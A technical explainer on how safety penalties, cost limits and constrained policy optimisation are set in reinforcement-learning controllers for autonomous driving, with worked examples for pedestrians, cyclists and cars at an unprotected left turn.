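# Safety constraints in reinforcement-learning controllers for autonomous driving, and how they are tuned for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles

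## Driving as a reinforcement-learning problem, and why participants differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make higher scores more likely. In autonomous driving, the program is a controller that steers and accelerates a car. Nearly all of its trial and error happens in a simulator, because an untrained controller will hit things. Researchers have trained such controllers for motorways, merging lanes and city intersections. A score based only on reaching the destination quickly doesn't account for danger, so someone must also define numerically what counts as unsafe and how much it matters. These numbers need to be different for pedestrians and cars.

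### The left turn as a learning problem

In an unprotected left turn, the turning car has no green arrow of its own, and oncoming traffic has a green light at the same time. Suppose the car driven by the controller, called the ego vehicle, is about to make this turn where traffic drives on the right. An oncoming car is going straight, a cyclist is riding beside that car in the bicycle lane, and a pedestrian is walking over the crossing at the entrance to the street that the ego vehicle will enter. These three are the participants, the usual term for other road users nearby.

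Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-learned Intelligence for Integrated Decision and Control of Automated Vehicles*, built almost exactly this scene in the traffic simulator SUMO, with 400 vehicles, 100 bicycles and 400 pedestrians an hour on each lane. In the run they describe, the ego vehicle arrives fast, slows to let the oncoming bicycles and cars through, switches to a path that fewer cars are heading for, and then stops again for people on the crossing.

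The **state** is the list of numbers that describes the scene at one instant. Ren and colleagues describe each participant with seven numbers: distance ahead, distance to the side, speed, heading, length, width, and a type label that is 0 for a vehicle, 1 for a bicycle and 2 for a pedestrian. Another 24 numbers cover the ego vehicle, the traffic light and the path to follow. The simulated sensors reach between 60 and 80 metres, miss participants hidden behind others, and add random noise to every reading. A neural network normally needs an input of fixed length, but the number of participants keeps changing, so the researchers run each participant's seven numbers through a small encoding network and add up the results.

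*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains its controller in the three-dimensional driving simulator CARLA and uses a state with less information. The state includes each participant's relative position, relative velocity and type, and a flag for whether the participant is present, but not body size.

The **policy** is the learned function that turns the state into an **action**. In Ren and colleagues' controller, an action is a front-wheel angle of up to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) either way and an acceleration between −3.0 and 1.5 metres per second squared. Lian and colleagues' policy likewise outputs steering and throttle or brake. Neither policy has a separate output for yielding to a cyclist, so the car yields through a series of braking commands.

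After each action the simulator returns a **reward**. In Lian and colleagues' design, the reward increases when the vehicle keeps close to a target speed or reaches its destination, and decreases when it drifts off the path, idles or collides. Ren and colleagues instead minimise squared deviations from the planned path, speed and heading, plus terms for turning the wheel or changing the acceleration sharply. An **episode** is one attempt at the intersection, from the approach until the ego vehicle gets across or crashes.

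A policy that chased only the next reward would never brake, since braking costs speed now and pays off later. The standard remedy is to maximise the whole stream of rewards while shrinking the distant ones, which is called **discounting**:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is the discount factor, usually slightly below 1. The choice of γ matters for safety. The simulation that Lian and colleagues use runs at 20 steps a second, so a crash five seconds away is 100 steps off. With a γ of 0.99, a common value, that crash counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of a crash now. A lower γ weakens the incentive to slow down early.

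Ren and colleagues sum 25 predicted steps (2.5 seconds) without discounting and ignore everything after that. An oncoming car 60 metres away at 50 km/h takes more than four seconds to reach a waiting ego vehicle, so the sum leaves out its arrival even though the sensors may well detect the car.

Training in a simulator then proceeds in rounds. Lian and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm. In outline, the policy gives the centre of a bell curve for each command, and the program draws the actual command at random from that curve, so the ego vehicle keeps trying slightly different actions. After 200,000 steps, the algorithm compares how each action turned out with what a second network, the critic, had predicted. It shifts the policy towards the actions that did better than predicted, and the next round begins. Their training runs to 4 million steps, or about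 56 hours of driving if one step is one tick of the simulator's clock. Ren and colleagues improve the policy more directly, using a model of how the scene will develop to calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the next 2.5 seconds.

Either way, the policy learns about cyclists only from how the simulated ones behave. In Lian and colleagues' scenario, a cyclist who runs the red light stands still until the ego vehicle comes within 25 metres. The simulator then draws one of three behaviours: rush across at 5 to 7 metres per second (40% of the time), yield (30%), or hesitate (30%), which means slowing as if to yield, pausing for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and then rushing across. Because the state covers only the present instant, a hesitating cyclist looks much like a yielding one during the pause. With these probabilities, half of the cyclists who slow down will ride out anyway, so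 a policy trained in this scenario has a strong incentive to stay cautious when a cyclist slows. That incentive would be much weaker if only 3% of cyclists hesitated.

### Why one rule does not fit all three

The policy receives the same kind of list of numbers for the oncoming car, the cyclist and the pedestrian, but they behave very differently. The body sizes in the table are those Ren and colleagues gave their simulated participants. The masses and speeds are ordinary round figures.

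| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and width | 0.48 × 0.48 m | 2.0 × 0.48 m | 4.8 × 2.0 m |
| Mass | 80 kg | 95 kg with bicycle | 1,500 kg or more |
| Usual speed in town | 5 km/h | 20 km/h | up to 50 km/h |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or so, running | 40 km/h or more | well over 150 km/h |
| Change of direction | within a step, even backwards | a quick swerve, but no reversing | along an arc |
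| Keeps to lanes | no | sometimes | mostly |
| Right of way in the left turn | yes, on the crossing | yes, going straight | yes, going straight |

The last row treats all three participants alike because, under ordinary traffic rules, the turning car gives way to each of them. But they differ in how predictably they move. A car going straight at 50 km/h will be further along the same lane in two seconds. Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis point out in *A Literature Review on Techniques for Describing and Modelling the Interaction* that pedestrians can change direction or speed abruptly, hesitate, or cross where they are not supposed to. Ren and colleagues add that neither bicycles nor pedestrians stick to lanes. They also think it reasonable for the ego vehicle to cut in on other cars fairly often, whereas it should tend to wait for pedestrians and cyclists.

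A single rule such as "keep two metres clear of every participant" would forbid normal driving and might still not protect pedestrians. In the simulation of Ren and colleagues, the car lanes are 3.75 metres wide and the cars 2.0 metres wide, so two cars side by side in the middle of their lanes are 1.75 metres apart. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers that distance in 1.25 seconds, so two metres may be far too little next to somebody at the kerb. Widening the margin to suit the pedestrian makes the problem with cars worse, and in dense traffic the ego vehicle might never be able to proceed.

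Participants also differ in how badly a collision is likely to hurt them. If a 1,500 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian and the two move on together, the car loses only about 5% of its speed, while the pedestrian is suddenly accelerated to about 95% of the car's original speed. Pedestrians and cyclists also lack the metal shell, seat belts and airbags that protect the occupants of another car, which is why the literature calls them vulnerable road users.

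How bad a collision is for somebody on foot depends heavily on speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, fitted a curve to 202 American crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over. The risk of a serious injury or death reached 10% at an impact speed of 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. For death alone the corresponding speeds were 50 and 68 km/h. With the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's front held at the sample's averages, their formula for serious injury or death comes down to

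p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091(v − 42.79)))

where v is the impact speed in km/h. It gives about 7% at 20 km/h, 16% at 30 km/h and 33% at 40 km/h. So in the range of speeds at which cars turn left and pull away, every ten km/h roughly doubles the risk. For a controller this means that braking helps even when it comes too late to avoid the collision.

The risk also depends on the height of the striking vehicle's front. Between 24 and 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rose from 9% to 52% for a vehicle with a front as high as the median passenger car's, and from 11% to 91% for one as high as the median pickup's. Monfort and Mueller published the peer-reviewed version in the *Journal of Safety Research* in September 2025. The sample is small and over-represents severe crashes, though the researchers used weighting to correct for that over-representation. The curve excludes children and cyclists.

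### How much of this happens at intersections

Traffic crashes in the United States killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024 and injured an estimated 71,635, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. About 18% of the deaths, or 1,270, happened at intersections. NHTSA's *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists* (2026) reports 1,103 cyclists killed and an estimated 52,887 injured, with 30% of the deaths, or about 330, at intersections. Pedestrian deaths are probably still falling. GHSA (2026), the association of state highway safety offices, projects 6,732 for 2025, which would be the third yearly fall in a row.

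Among all road users in the United States, roughly a quarter of traffic deaths and half of traffic injuries happen at intersections, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*. In the European Union, junctions account for 18% of road deaths, and 63% of those deaths involve vulnerable road users, according to European Commission figures summarized in the road-safety observatory NRSO's *European Commission Junctions Facts and Figures Report July 2024* (2024).

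Intersections are a sensible place to test constraints because pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles meet there. But 73% of the American pedestrian deaths happened elsewhere, so a controller that handled intersections perfectly would still face most of the situations in which pedestrians are killed.

### Two measures: time to collision and jerk

**Time to collision** is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. When one car follows another, it is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap closes. For crossing paths, one projects both road users forward to find when their bodies would first overlap. If the ego vehicle is 9 metres short of the crossing at 6 metres per second, and a pedestrian is 2.1 metres from its path, walking at 1.4 metres per second, both get there in 1.5 seconds, which is the time to collision. Lian and colleagues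 count a participant as a collision risk when the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds.

Time to collision is least reliable for the most vulnerable road users because it assumes constant speed and direction. That assumption usually holds for a few seconds for an oncoming car. But when a pedestrian stops at the kerb, the calculation assumes she will stay there, so the time to collision becomes infinite, even though a single step could bring it back down to about a second.

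The meaning of a given value also depends on speed. If a participant is standing in the road 1.5 seconds ahead and the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the maximum for Ren and colleagues' simulated car, it stops in time only if it was travelling at less than 9 metres per second, about 32 km/h. Real cars can brake harder in an emergency, so they can stop in time from a higher speed, but that speed still has a limit.

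**Jerk** is the rate of change of acceleration, in metres per second cubed, and is the usual measure of discomfort. If braking rises from zero to 3 metres per second squared in half a second, the jerk is 6 and passengers feel a lurch. If the same rise takes two seconds, the jerk is 1.5 and most people would barely notice. Lian and colleagues average the size of the jerk over the whole episode. Jerk is connected to time to collision, because a controller that waits until the time to collision is short has to brake abruptly.

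### Where safety can enter, and what is public about cars on the road

A designer can build safety into such a controller in three ways. The first is to deduct points from the reward for unsafe events, so that the policy avoids them as long as the penalty outweighs what it would gain. The second is to measure danger separately from the reward during training and require its average to stay below a set limit. The third is to leave the policy unchanged and add a run-time check that replaces an unsafe action before the vehicle carries it out. Lian and colleagues divide the field in much the same way, and their own controller combines the first two methods. Each method requires the designer to choose numbers, such as the size of the penalty, the limit on average danger or the distance that counts as too close, and these can differ for pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming cars.

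Those numbers are mostly unknown for cars that carry the public. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has said publicly that it uses reinforcement learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop in which the driving model practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties based on feedback from a second model, called the Critic. On board the car, a separate validation layer verifies the learned model's trajectories. The post describes a reward and a run-time check, but it mentions no cost limit. It also omits the penalty sizes, the criteria for rejecting a trajectory, and whether any of this differs between a pedestrian and a truck.

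Waymo claims more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, across well over 100 million autonomous miles. If that is right, the record is very good, but it covers the whole system, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it comes from reinforcement learning or from any particular constraint. The service keeps growing. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported in May that a new vehicle would take riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix without human supervision. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported in February that Waymo was training its technology on rare situations in artificially generated worlds. Other developers may well train their planners similarly.

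Academic researchers publish their penalties and limits, but few have a car to test them on. Orfanou and colleagues mention one reinforcement-learning system for choosing a safe speed that ran in a real vehicle on a test track with emulated pedestrians. Most of the studies they reviewed relied on simulated data, driving simulators or virtual reality.

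## Penalties in the reward

A collision penalty and the reward for progress count toward the same total, so how cautiously the policy drives depends on the size of the penalty relative to the other reward terms.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most designers add these terms together. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives a typical example for a controller that drives in a simulated town in CARLA.

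| Purpose | Points at each step |
|---|---|
| Progress | plus the forward speed in m/s |
| Speed limit | −10 above 8 m/s |
| Path tracking | minus the distance from the lane centre in metres, and a further −1 beyond 2 m |
| Comfort | small deductions for steering sharply, larger at speed |
| Following distance | −10 within 8 m of the car in front, unless the ego vehicle is braking hard |
| Delay | −0.1 |
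| Collision | −200 |

Driving at 8 metres per second earns almost 8 points a step, so the 200-point penalty for a collision cancels about 25 steps of good driving. The penalty's effect depends on the size of the other rewards. If the designer doubled the points for speed and changed nothing else, a collision would cancel only half as many steps.

### How much risk a penalty allows

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left and a gap appears in the oncoming traffic. Taking this gap instead of waiting for the next one saves time worth 2 points, and a collision costs 100. If p is the probability of a collision, taking the gap pays on average when p × 100 is less than 2, so when p is below 2%. In general, a policy that maximises expected reward goes when

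p < gain from not waiting / collision penalty

With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%. (The 2% is strictly 1.96%, because a car that crashes saves no time.) The policy never calculates this threshold explicitly, but successful training pushes its behaviour towards the same result.

Both thresholds are far too high for a real car. A car that made 20 such turns a day, each at the threshold, would crash on average every two and a half days with the smaller penalty and every 25 days with the larger one.

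The designer can also set a penalty for each type of participant. With 1,000 points for a pedestrian and 100 for a car, the policy takes a gap that carries a 1% risk of hitting a car but waits if the same 1% applies to a pedestrian. When both are present, the risks add up, and the policy goes if

p(pedestrian) × 1,000 + p(car) × 100 < 2

A 0.1% risk to the pedestrian uses up half of the allowance and leaves room for a 1% risk to the car.

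The weakness of this method is that the policy accepts more risk when it gains more by going. If traffic is so dense that the next gap is a minute away, going now may be worth 10 points instead of 2, and the penalty of 1,000 then allows a 1% risk of hitting the pedestrian. The policy therefore takes its largest risks at the busiest junctions, where most of the pedestrians are.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied similar reasoning to whole trips. They examined ten published driving rewards closely and could score nine. Seven of the nine give a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. The researchers then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. By their rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked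 for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

These results describe the rewards, not the trained policies. A policy trained on a lenient reward may still crash rarely, because crashes are penalized and often easy to avoid. The leniency matters when safety and speed conflict, as in a left turn across traffic.

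Lenient rewards are still in use. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, but it can keep driving afterwards. A car that collides once and then reaches its goal therefore scores 0.25, more than the zero it would score by never setting off.

### Why the penalty cannot simply be enormous

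A larger penalty lowers the accepted risk, but when the gain is 2, reducing that risk to one in a million would require a penalty of 2 million. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that penalties this large make learning impractical.

Let p now be the probability that a whole episode ends in an accident. Such an episode scores −r in total, and every other episode scores between −1 and 1. Accidents then lower the average score by p × r. If that product is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more manoeuvres can come out ahead of a careful one, so r must be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the score R, which measures how widely the scores scatter around their average, satisfies

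Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

If the probability of an accident in an episode is one in 10,000 and the penalty is 100,000, accidents lower the average score by 10 points, which is plenty to discourage them. But the variance is about a million, so the standard deviation is about 1,000, while the scores of ordinary episodes differ by at most 2 points. Estimating the average score with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 100 million episodes. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors consider a much lower accident probability, one in a billion.

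The learner also has to encounter an accident before it can learn from one, which takes 1/p episodes on average. The training run of Lian and colleagues lasted 4 million steps at 20 steps a second. If one crossing takes 20 seconds, that is 10,000 crossings, and an accident with a probability of one in 10,000 would occur about once in the run. Each of their training rounds would contain 500 crossings, and about 19 rounds in 20 would contain no accident. In those rounds, going sooner scores better, so the policy learns to go sooner. When an accident does occur, that episode scores −100,000. The basic learning rule weights every action in an episode by the episode's total score, so it discourages everything the ego vehicle did in that episode, including steering that had nothing to do with the crash.

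Several methods partly remedy this. Proximal policy optimisation limits how far the policy can move in one round, which softens the shock but adds no information about accidents. Simulators can stage dangerous encounters far more often than real traffic produces them, as Lian and colleagues do with their red-light-running cyclists. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reports that its measure of risk stayed near zero almost all the time, with occasional spikes, so its algorithm stores past moments and replays the ones it predicted badly more often. These methods considerably weaken the argument where somebody thought to simulate the danger, but the 1/p problem remains for other dangers.

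Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety should not depend on the learned part of the controller. In their design, the policy only chooses goals, and a fixed planner finds a path that respects hard limits. This approach belongs with the run-time checks in "Limits enforced on every action". They demonstrated it on cars merging across one another's paths, but they used proprietary software and did not compare it with other methods, so the support for their argument against large penalties is mathematical.

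Large penalties can also make the critic network harder to train. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) penalises a collision at speed v by 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points. The penalty is 36,500 points at the top speed of 6 metres per second and 1,500 at 1 metre per second, while standing still is penalised by 4 points a step. To avoid waiting another ten steps, the policy should accept a collision risk of up to about 0.1% at top speed and 2.7% at 1 metre per second. It is sensible to penalise faster collisions more, but the predicted score changes so abruptly near a collision that a network has difficulty learning it. The paper therefore splits the prediction into a smooth part for ordinary driving and a separate part for collisions.

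An untrained policy may also learn never to enter the junction. Suppose that early in training it crashes in 30% of its attempts, that a successful crossing earns 25 points and that a crash deducts 1,000. An attempt then scores 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 1,000, or about −283 on average, while waiting at the line scores zero. The policy therefore learns to wait, and it hardly practises crossing, so it doesn't learn that better driving would make crossing safe. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* warns that if the penalty in its lane-keeping term is too large, the car likewise tends to wait until the episode runs out. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

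Designers often penalize waiting so that the car will move, but this can encourage collisions. *Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning with Expert Demonstrations for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) deducts 0.1 points per step and 10 for a collision. On those two terms alone, waiting 100 steps behind an obstacle loses as many points as driving into it. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues describe how a policy may score better by crashing when the car's path is blocked, where a human driver would wait.

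### Penalties for near misses

Collisions are rare, so many designers also deduct points whenever the ego vehicle comes too close to another road user, which lets the policy learn from the more frequent close calls. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards with a moderate penalty for a pedestrian inside a fixed safety buffer, and others that penalize a short time to collision. In *Behavioral decision-making for urban autonomous driving in the presence of pedestrians* (2020), the penalty begins when a pedestrian's time to collision falls to 3 seconds and grows by one point for each second below that. At 1 second it is 2 points per step, compared with 10 for a collision.

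Abouelazm and colleagues favour time to collision over distance, because a car in the next lane can be close without being dangerous. They recommend combining a continuous time-to-collision term with a separate penalty for actual collisions.

The trouble with near-miss penalties is that a policy can reduce them without becoming safer:

- If the penalty applies at every step inside a 10-metre buffer, a car that passes through at 5 metres per second pays for 40 steps at 20 steps a second. At 10 metres per second it pays for only 20. Monfort and Mueller's curve gives a risk of serious injury of about 6% at the lower speed and 25% at the higher one, should the car hit the pedestrian.
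- A time-to-collision penalty disappears as soon as the projected paths no longer meet. A car that passes 30 centimetres from a pedestrian's shoulder pays nothing.
- With the 2020 penalty above, five steps at a time to collision of 1 second cost as much as hitting the pedestrian. If the collision ends the episode, a long near miss can score worse than a crash.
- Some rewards pay a small bonus for every step without a collision, and a parked car collects it indefinitely.

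These loopholes follow from the formulas, but there is less evidence that trained policies exploit them. Knox and colleagues found rewards for desirable-looking behaviour, such as keeping away from other vehicles, in 13 of 19 publications, but no blatantly catastrophic loophole. They suspect that designers had already removed the worst ones by trial and error. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the policy drove acceptably. These adjustments may fix the behaviour the designers saw, but nobody knows how the resulting reward works in other situations.

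There is a mathematical way to close some of these loopholes. Instead of charging for each step spent in danger, the designer charges for changes in danger:

extra reward = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Φ is zero in safe states and more negative the more dangerous the state is, and γ is the discount factor. The car loses points when it enters the buffer and regains them when it leaves, so the discounted total of this extra reward over a whole episode doesn't depend on the route or the speed. The extra reward can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best. But it also gives no net penalty for a near miss that ends safely. If frightening a pedestrian counts as harm in itself, as it does in the 2020 paper, the penalty for it should stay in the main reward.

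### A risk-aware reward at unsignalled intersections

After their review, members of the same group built a more careful reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) tests it in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights. The controller receives camera images and laser scans, and chooses a target speed and a position in the lane. It earns up to 50 points for arriving, loses 50 for leaving the road, and loses between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed. There is no penalty for running out of time, because the researchers didn't want to discourage necessary waiting.

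At all other steps, progress and risk carry equal weight, while speed and lane-keeping count for a quarter as much and comfort for a sixteenth. Half of the risk term depends on fixed clearances around other vehicles, and half on how those vehicles are moving. For an obstacle ahead, the second half uses the distance the ego vehicle would need to stop if it first accelerated for 0.3 seconds and then braked gently, which is 9.7 metres at 6 metres per second. For crossing vehicles, it uses time to collision, with the penalty starting at 7 seconds and reaching its maximum at 0.7 seconds. Only the most dangerous vehicle or obstacle counts at any moment.

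The researchers trained one controller with the full reward and another without the risk term, then tested both at three intersections that neither had seen in training. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
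| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The collision rate fell by 21 percentage points on average, which seems to be the 21% reported in the abstract. Relative to the starting rates, the reduction is about 42%, a large improvement from changing only the reward. In the lightest traffic, the better controller still crashed in a fifth of its episodes.

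In dense traffic, the share of episodes in which the car left the road rose from zero to one in eight. The researchers call this increase slight and a necessary trade-off, but it is more worrying than that suggests. Their simulation contained only vehicles and static obstacles, whereas the space beside a city street is often a pavement with people on it. A controller that avoids cars by leaving the road could therefore move the danger from car occupants to pedestrians.

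### Penalties that differ by participant

Most published rewards apply the same collision penalty whatever the car hits. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues cites a dozen works with a fixed penalty and only two that vary it. One of the two, *CIRL* (2018), deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, so it gives pedestrians no more protection than vehicles.

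Li and Okhrin's controller loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and earns 25 for reaching its destination. Any collision also ends the episode and forfeits the 25 points, so the full loss is 35 points for a vehicle and 40 for a pedestrian or cyclist. That is a difference of only 14%, although the penalty itself is 50% higher for pedestrians and cyclists. If not waiting gained it 2 points, the controller would accept a collision risk of up to 5.7% with a vehicle and 5.0% with a pedestrian or cyclist, ignoring the smaller rewards for speed and progress. Li and Okhrin also limit the controller's expected risk separately from the penalty.

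Equal treatment can even put pedestrians at a disadvantage. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) compares two rewards. The simpler one deducts one point for each person involved in a collision, so the penalty for hitting a car with two people inside is twice the penalty for hitting one pedestrian, although the people in the car are much better protected. The second reward uses estimates of injury risk instead, the idea behind "Weighing participants by expected harm".

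The best-known scores that differ by participant come from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. It's a test score and not a training reward, but entrants naturally tune their systems to it. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current version, each infraction has a coefficient: 1.0 for a collision with a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.60 for a static object. The percentage of the route completed is multiplied by

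1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

An otherwise perfect run scores 100. One collision with a pedestrian reduces the score to 50, one with a vehicle to 58.8, and one with a static object to 62.5. Although the pedestrian coefficient is 43% higher than the vehicle coefficient, the first pedestrian collision deducts only 21% more points (50 against 41.2). The pedestrian coefficient is 2.5 times the one for running a red light. The coefficients don't depend on impact speed, and there is no separate category for cyclists. The simulator's catalogue lists bicycles as vehicles, so hitting a cyclist presumably carries the same penalty as hitting a car.

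In the previous version, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision multiplied the score by 0.50 for a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle or 0.65 for a static object. A first collision with a pedestrian therefore took 25% more off the score than one with a vehicle. CARLA replaced this formula in March 2025 because entrants had discovered that they could score higher by stopping partway. For example, a car that had completed 60% of its route and expected one more vehicle collision on the rest had nothing to gain from continuing, since finishing with that collision would multiply 100 by 0.60 and also give 60. Under the new formula, each further collision takes a smaller share of the remaining score, so finishing the route is more often worthwhile. However, a system that has already hit several road users also loses less by hitting another.

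How well penalties work thus depends on how well the designer chooses them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, He, Zou and colleagues compared a safety reward with explicit constraints and with restrictions on what the policy may try during training. A standard algorithm performed well when the safety reward was well designed. When it wasn't, they found constraints to be the better choice, since the designer sets a limit on danger directly instead of guessing how many points to deduct for a collision.

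## Limits on expected cost during training

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training program searches for the collision penalty that produces it.

The formal problem is a **constrained Markov decision process**. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds one or more costs, which the program records separately from the reward. A cost might be 1 whenever the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian and 0 otherwise. With K costs, the task is to

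maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C1(π) ≤ d₁, …, J_CK(π) ≤ d_K

J_R(π) is the average total reward per episode under the policy π, J_C1(π) is the average total of the first cost, and d₁ is the limit on J_C1(π). All totals are discounted. A policy that exceeds any limit is unacceptable, however much reward it earns. Lian and colleagues use this form, with several costs, for their intersection with cyclists, pedestrians and cars.

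### The Lagrangian method, step by step

Nobody knows in advance which policies meet the limits, so a program can't simply search among those. The usual solution is the Lagrangian method, which turns each limit into a penalty of adjustable size. The policy maximises

J_R(π) − λ₁(J_C1(π) − d₁) − … − λ_K(J_CK(π) − d_K)

Each λ is a **Lagrange multiplier**, a weight that can't fall below zero. Training repeats four steps:

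1. The policy drives a batch of episodes, and the program records the reward and every cost.
2. One critic network learns to predict future reward and another learns to predict future cost, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The program also averages each cost over the batch.
3. The program makes actions more likely if they did better than predicted, counting reward minus λ times cost.
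4. The program changes each multiplier by η × (average cost − limit), where η is a step size, and resets it to zero if the result is negative.

Here are three rounds of 1,000 episodes each, with invented numbers. Every collision has a cost of 1. The limits are 0.01 for pedestrians and 0.05 for vehicles, η is 1,000, and both multipliers start at 50.

| Round | Pedestrian collisions per episode | Pedestrian multiplier | Vehicle collisions per episode | Vehicle multiplier |
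|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 50 → 80 | 0.060 | 50 → 60 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 80 → 90 | 0.045 | 60 → 55 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 90 → 88 | 0.052 | 55 → 57 |

In the first round, the pedestrian collision rate exceeds its limit by 0.03, so the multiplier rises by 30. By the third round, the measured rate is below the limit and the multiplier falls slightly. However, the true rate could easily be above 1%, because the policy hit 8 pedestrians in 1,000 episodes and such a count varies by chance by about 3 in either direction.

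A multiplier of 88 has the same effect on the policy as a penalty of 88 points for hitting a pedestrian, so the policy still takes its largest risks where waiting loses the most points. If going now gains 10 points, the policy goes even when the risk of hitting the pedestrian is as high as 11%. The average risk can stay below 1% because most gaps are much safer.

Unlike a fixed penalty, a multiplier changes with the policy's behaviour. The untrained policy from the previous section crashes in 30% of its attempts and earns 25 points for a successful crossing, so it stops entering the junction when a crash deducts 1,000. Under the Lagrangian method with a limit of 0.01, the multiplier falls by 10 points each round while the car waits, because a waiting car has no collisions. Once the multiplier is below about 58, the expected reward for entering exceeds the expected penalty (0.7 × 25 > 0.3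 × 58), and the policy starts attempting the crossing again. But if it still crashes 30% of the time, the multiplier rises by 290 points after one round and the car stops entering again.

Such swings are a well-known weakness of the method. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives them from the objective. For a fixed policy with average cost c and cost limit d, the part of the objective that depends on the multiplier λ is λ(d − c), which is linear in λ. The exact solution for λ is therefore zero when c is below d and the largest permitted value when c is above d. Updating λ in small steps softens this jump, but λ then lags behind the policy because it rises only after the average cost has exceeded the limit.

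One remedy from control engineering is a PID update. The ordinary Lagrangian update accumulates past excesses over the cost limit, and a PID update also accounts for how large the excess is now and how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and reports less oscillation during training, though only in simulation.

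### Restricting each policy step

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO, 2017) introduced a method that predicts a new policy's cost before adopting it. At each update, the method searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that have a predicted cost within the limit and differ only slightly from the current policy. The second condition, called a trust region, is necessary because the predictions are based on episodes that the current policy drove, so they are unreliable for a policy that drives very differently.

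If Δ is the change in the policy network's weights, the program solves

maximise g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here g and b describe how the reward and the cost change with the weights, and c is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit. H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the choice of actions, and δ is the largest alteration allowed. When no permitted step brings the cost under the limit, the program ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. If the cost is 0.04, the limit is 0.01 and the largest permitted step lowers the cost by 0.01, it does this for three updates.

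The CPO paper also proves how far an update can overshoot. As long as a permitted step exists, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's next action is expected to raise or lower the cost. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.95, the second term is 17ε, so the guarantee can be very loose. Actual overshoots may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't show that they are.

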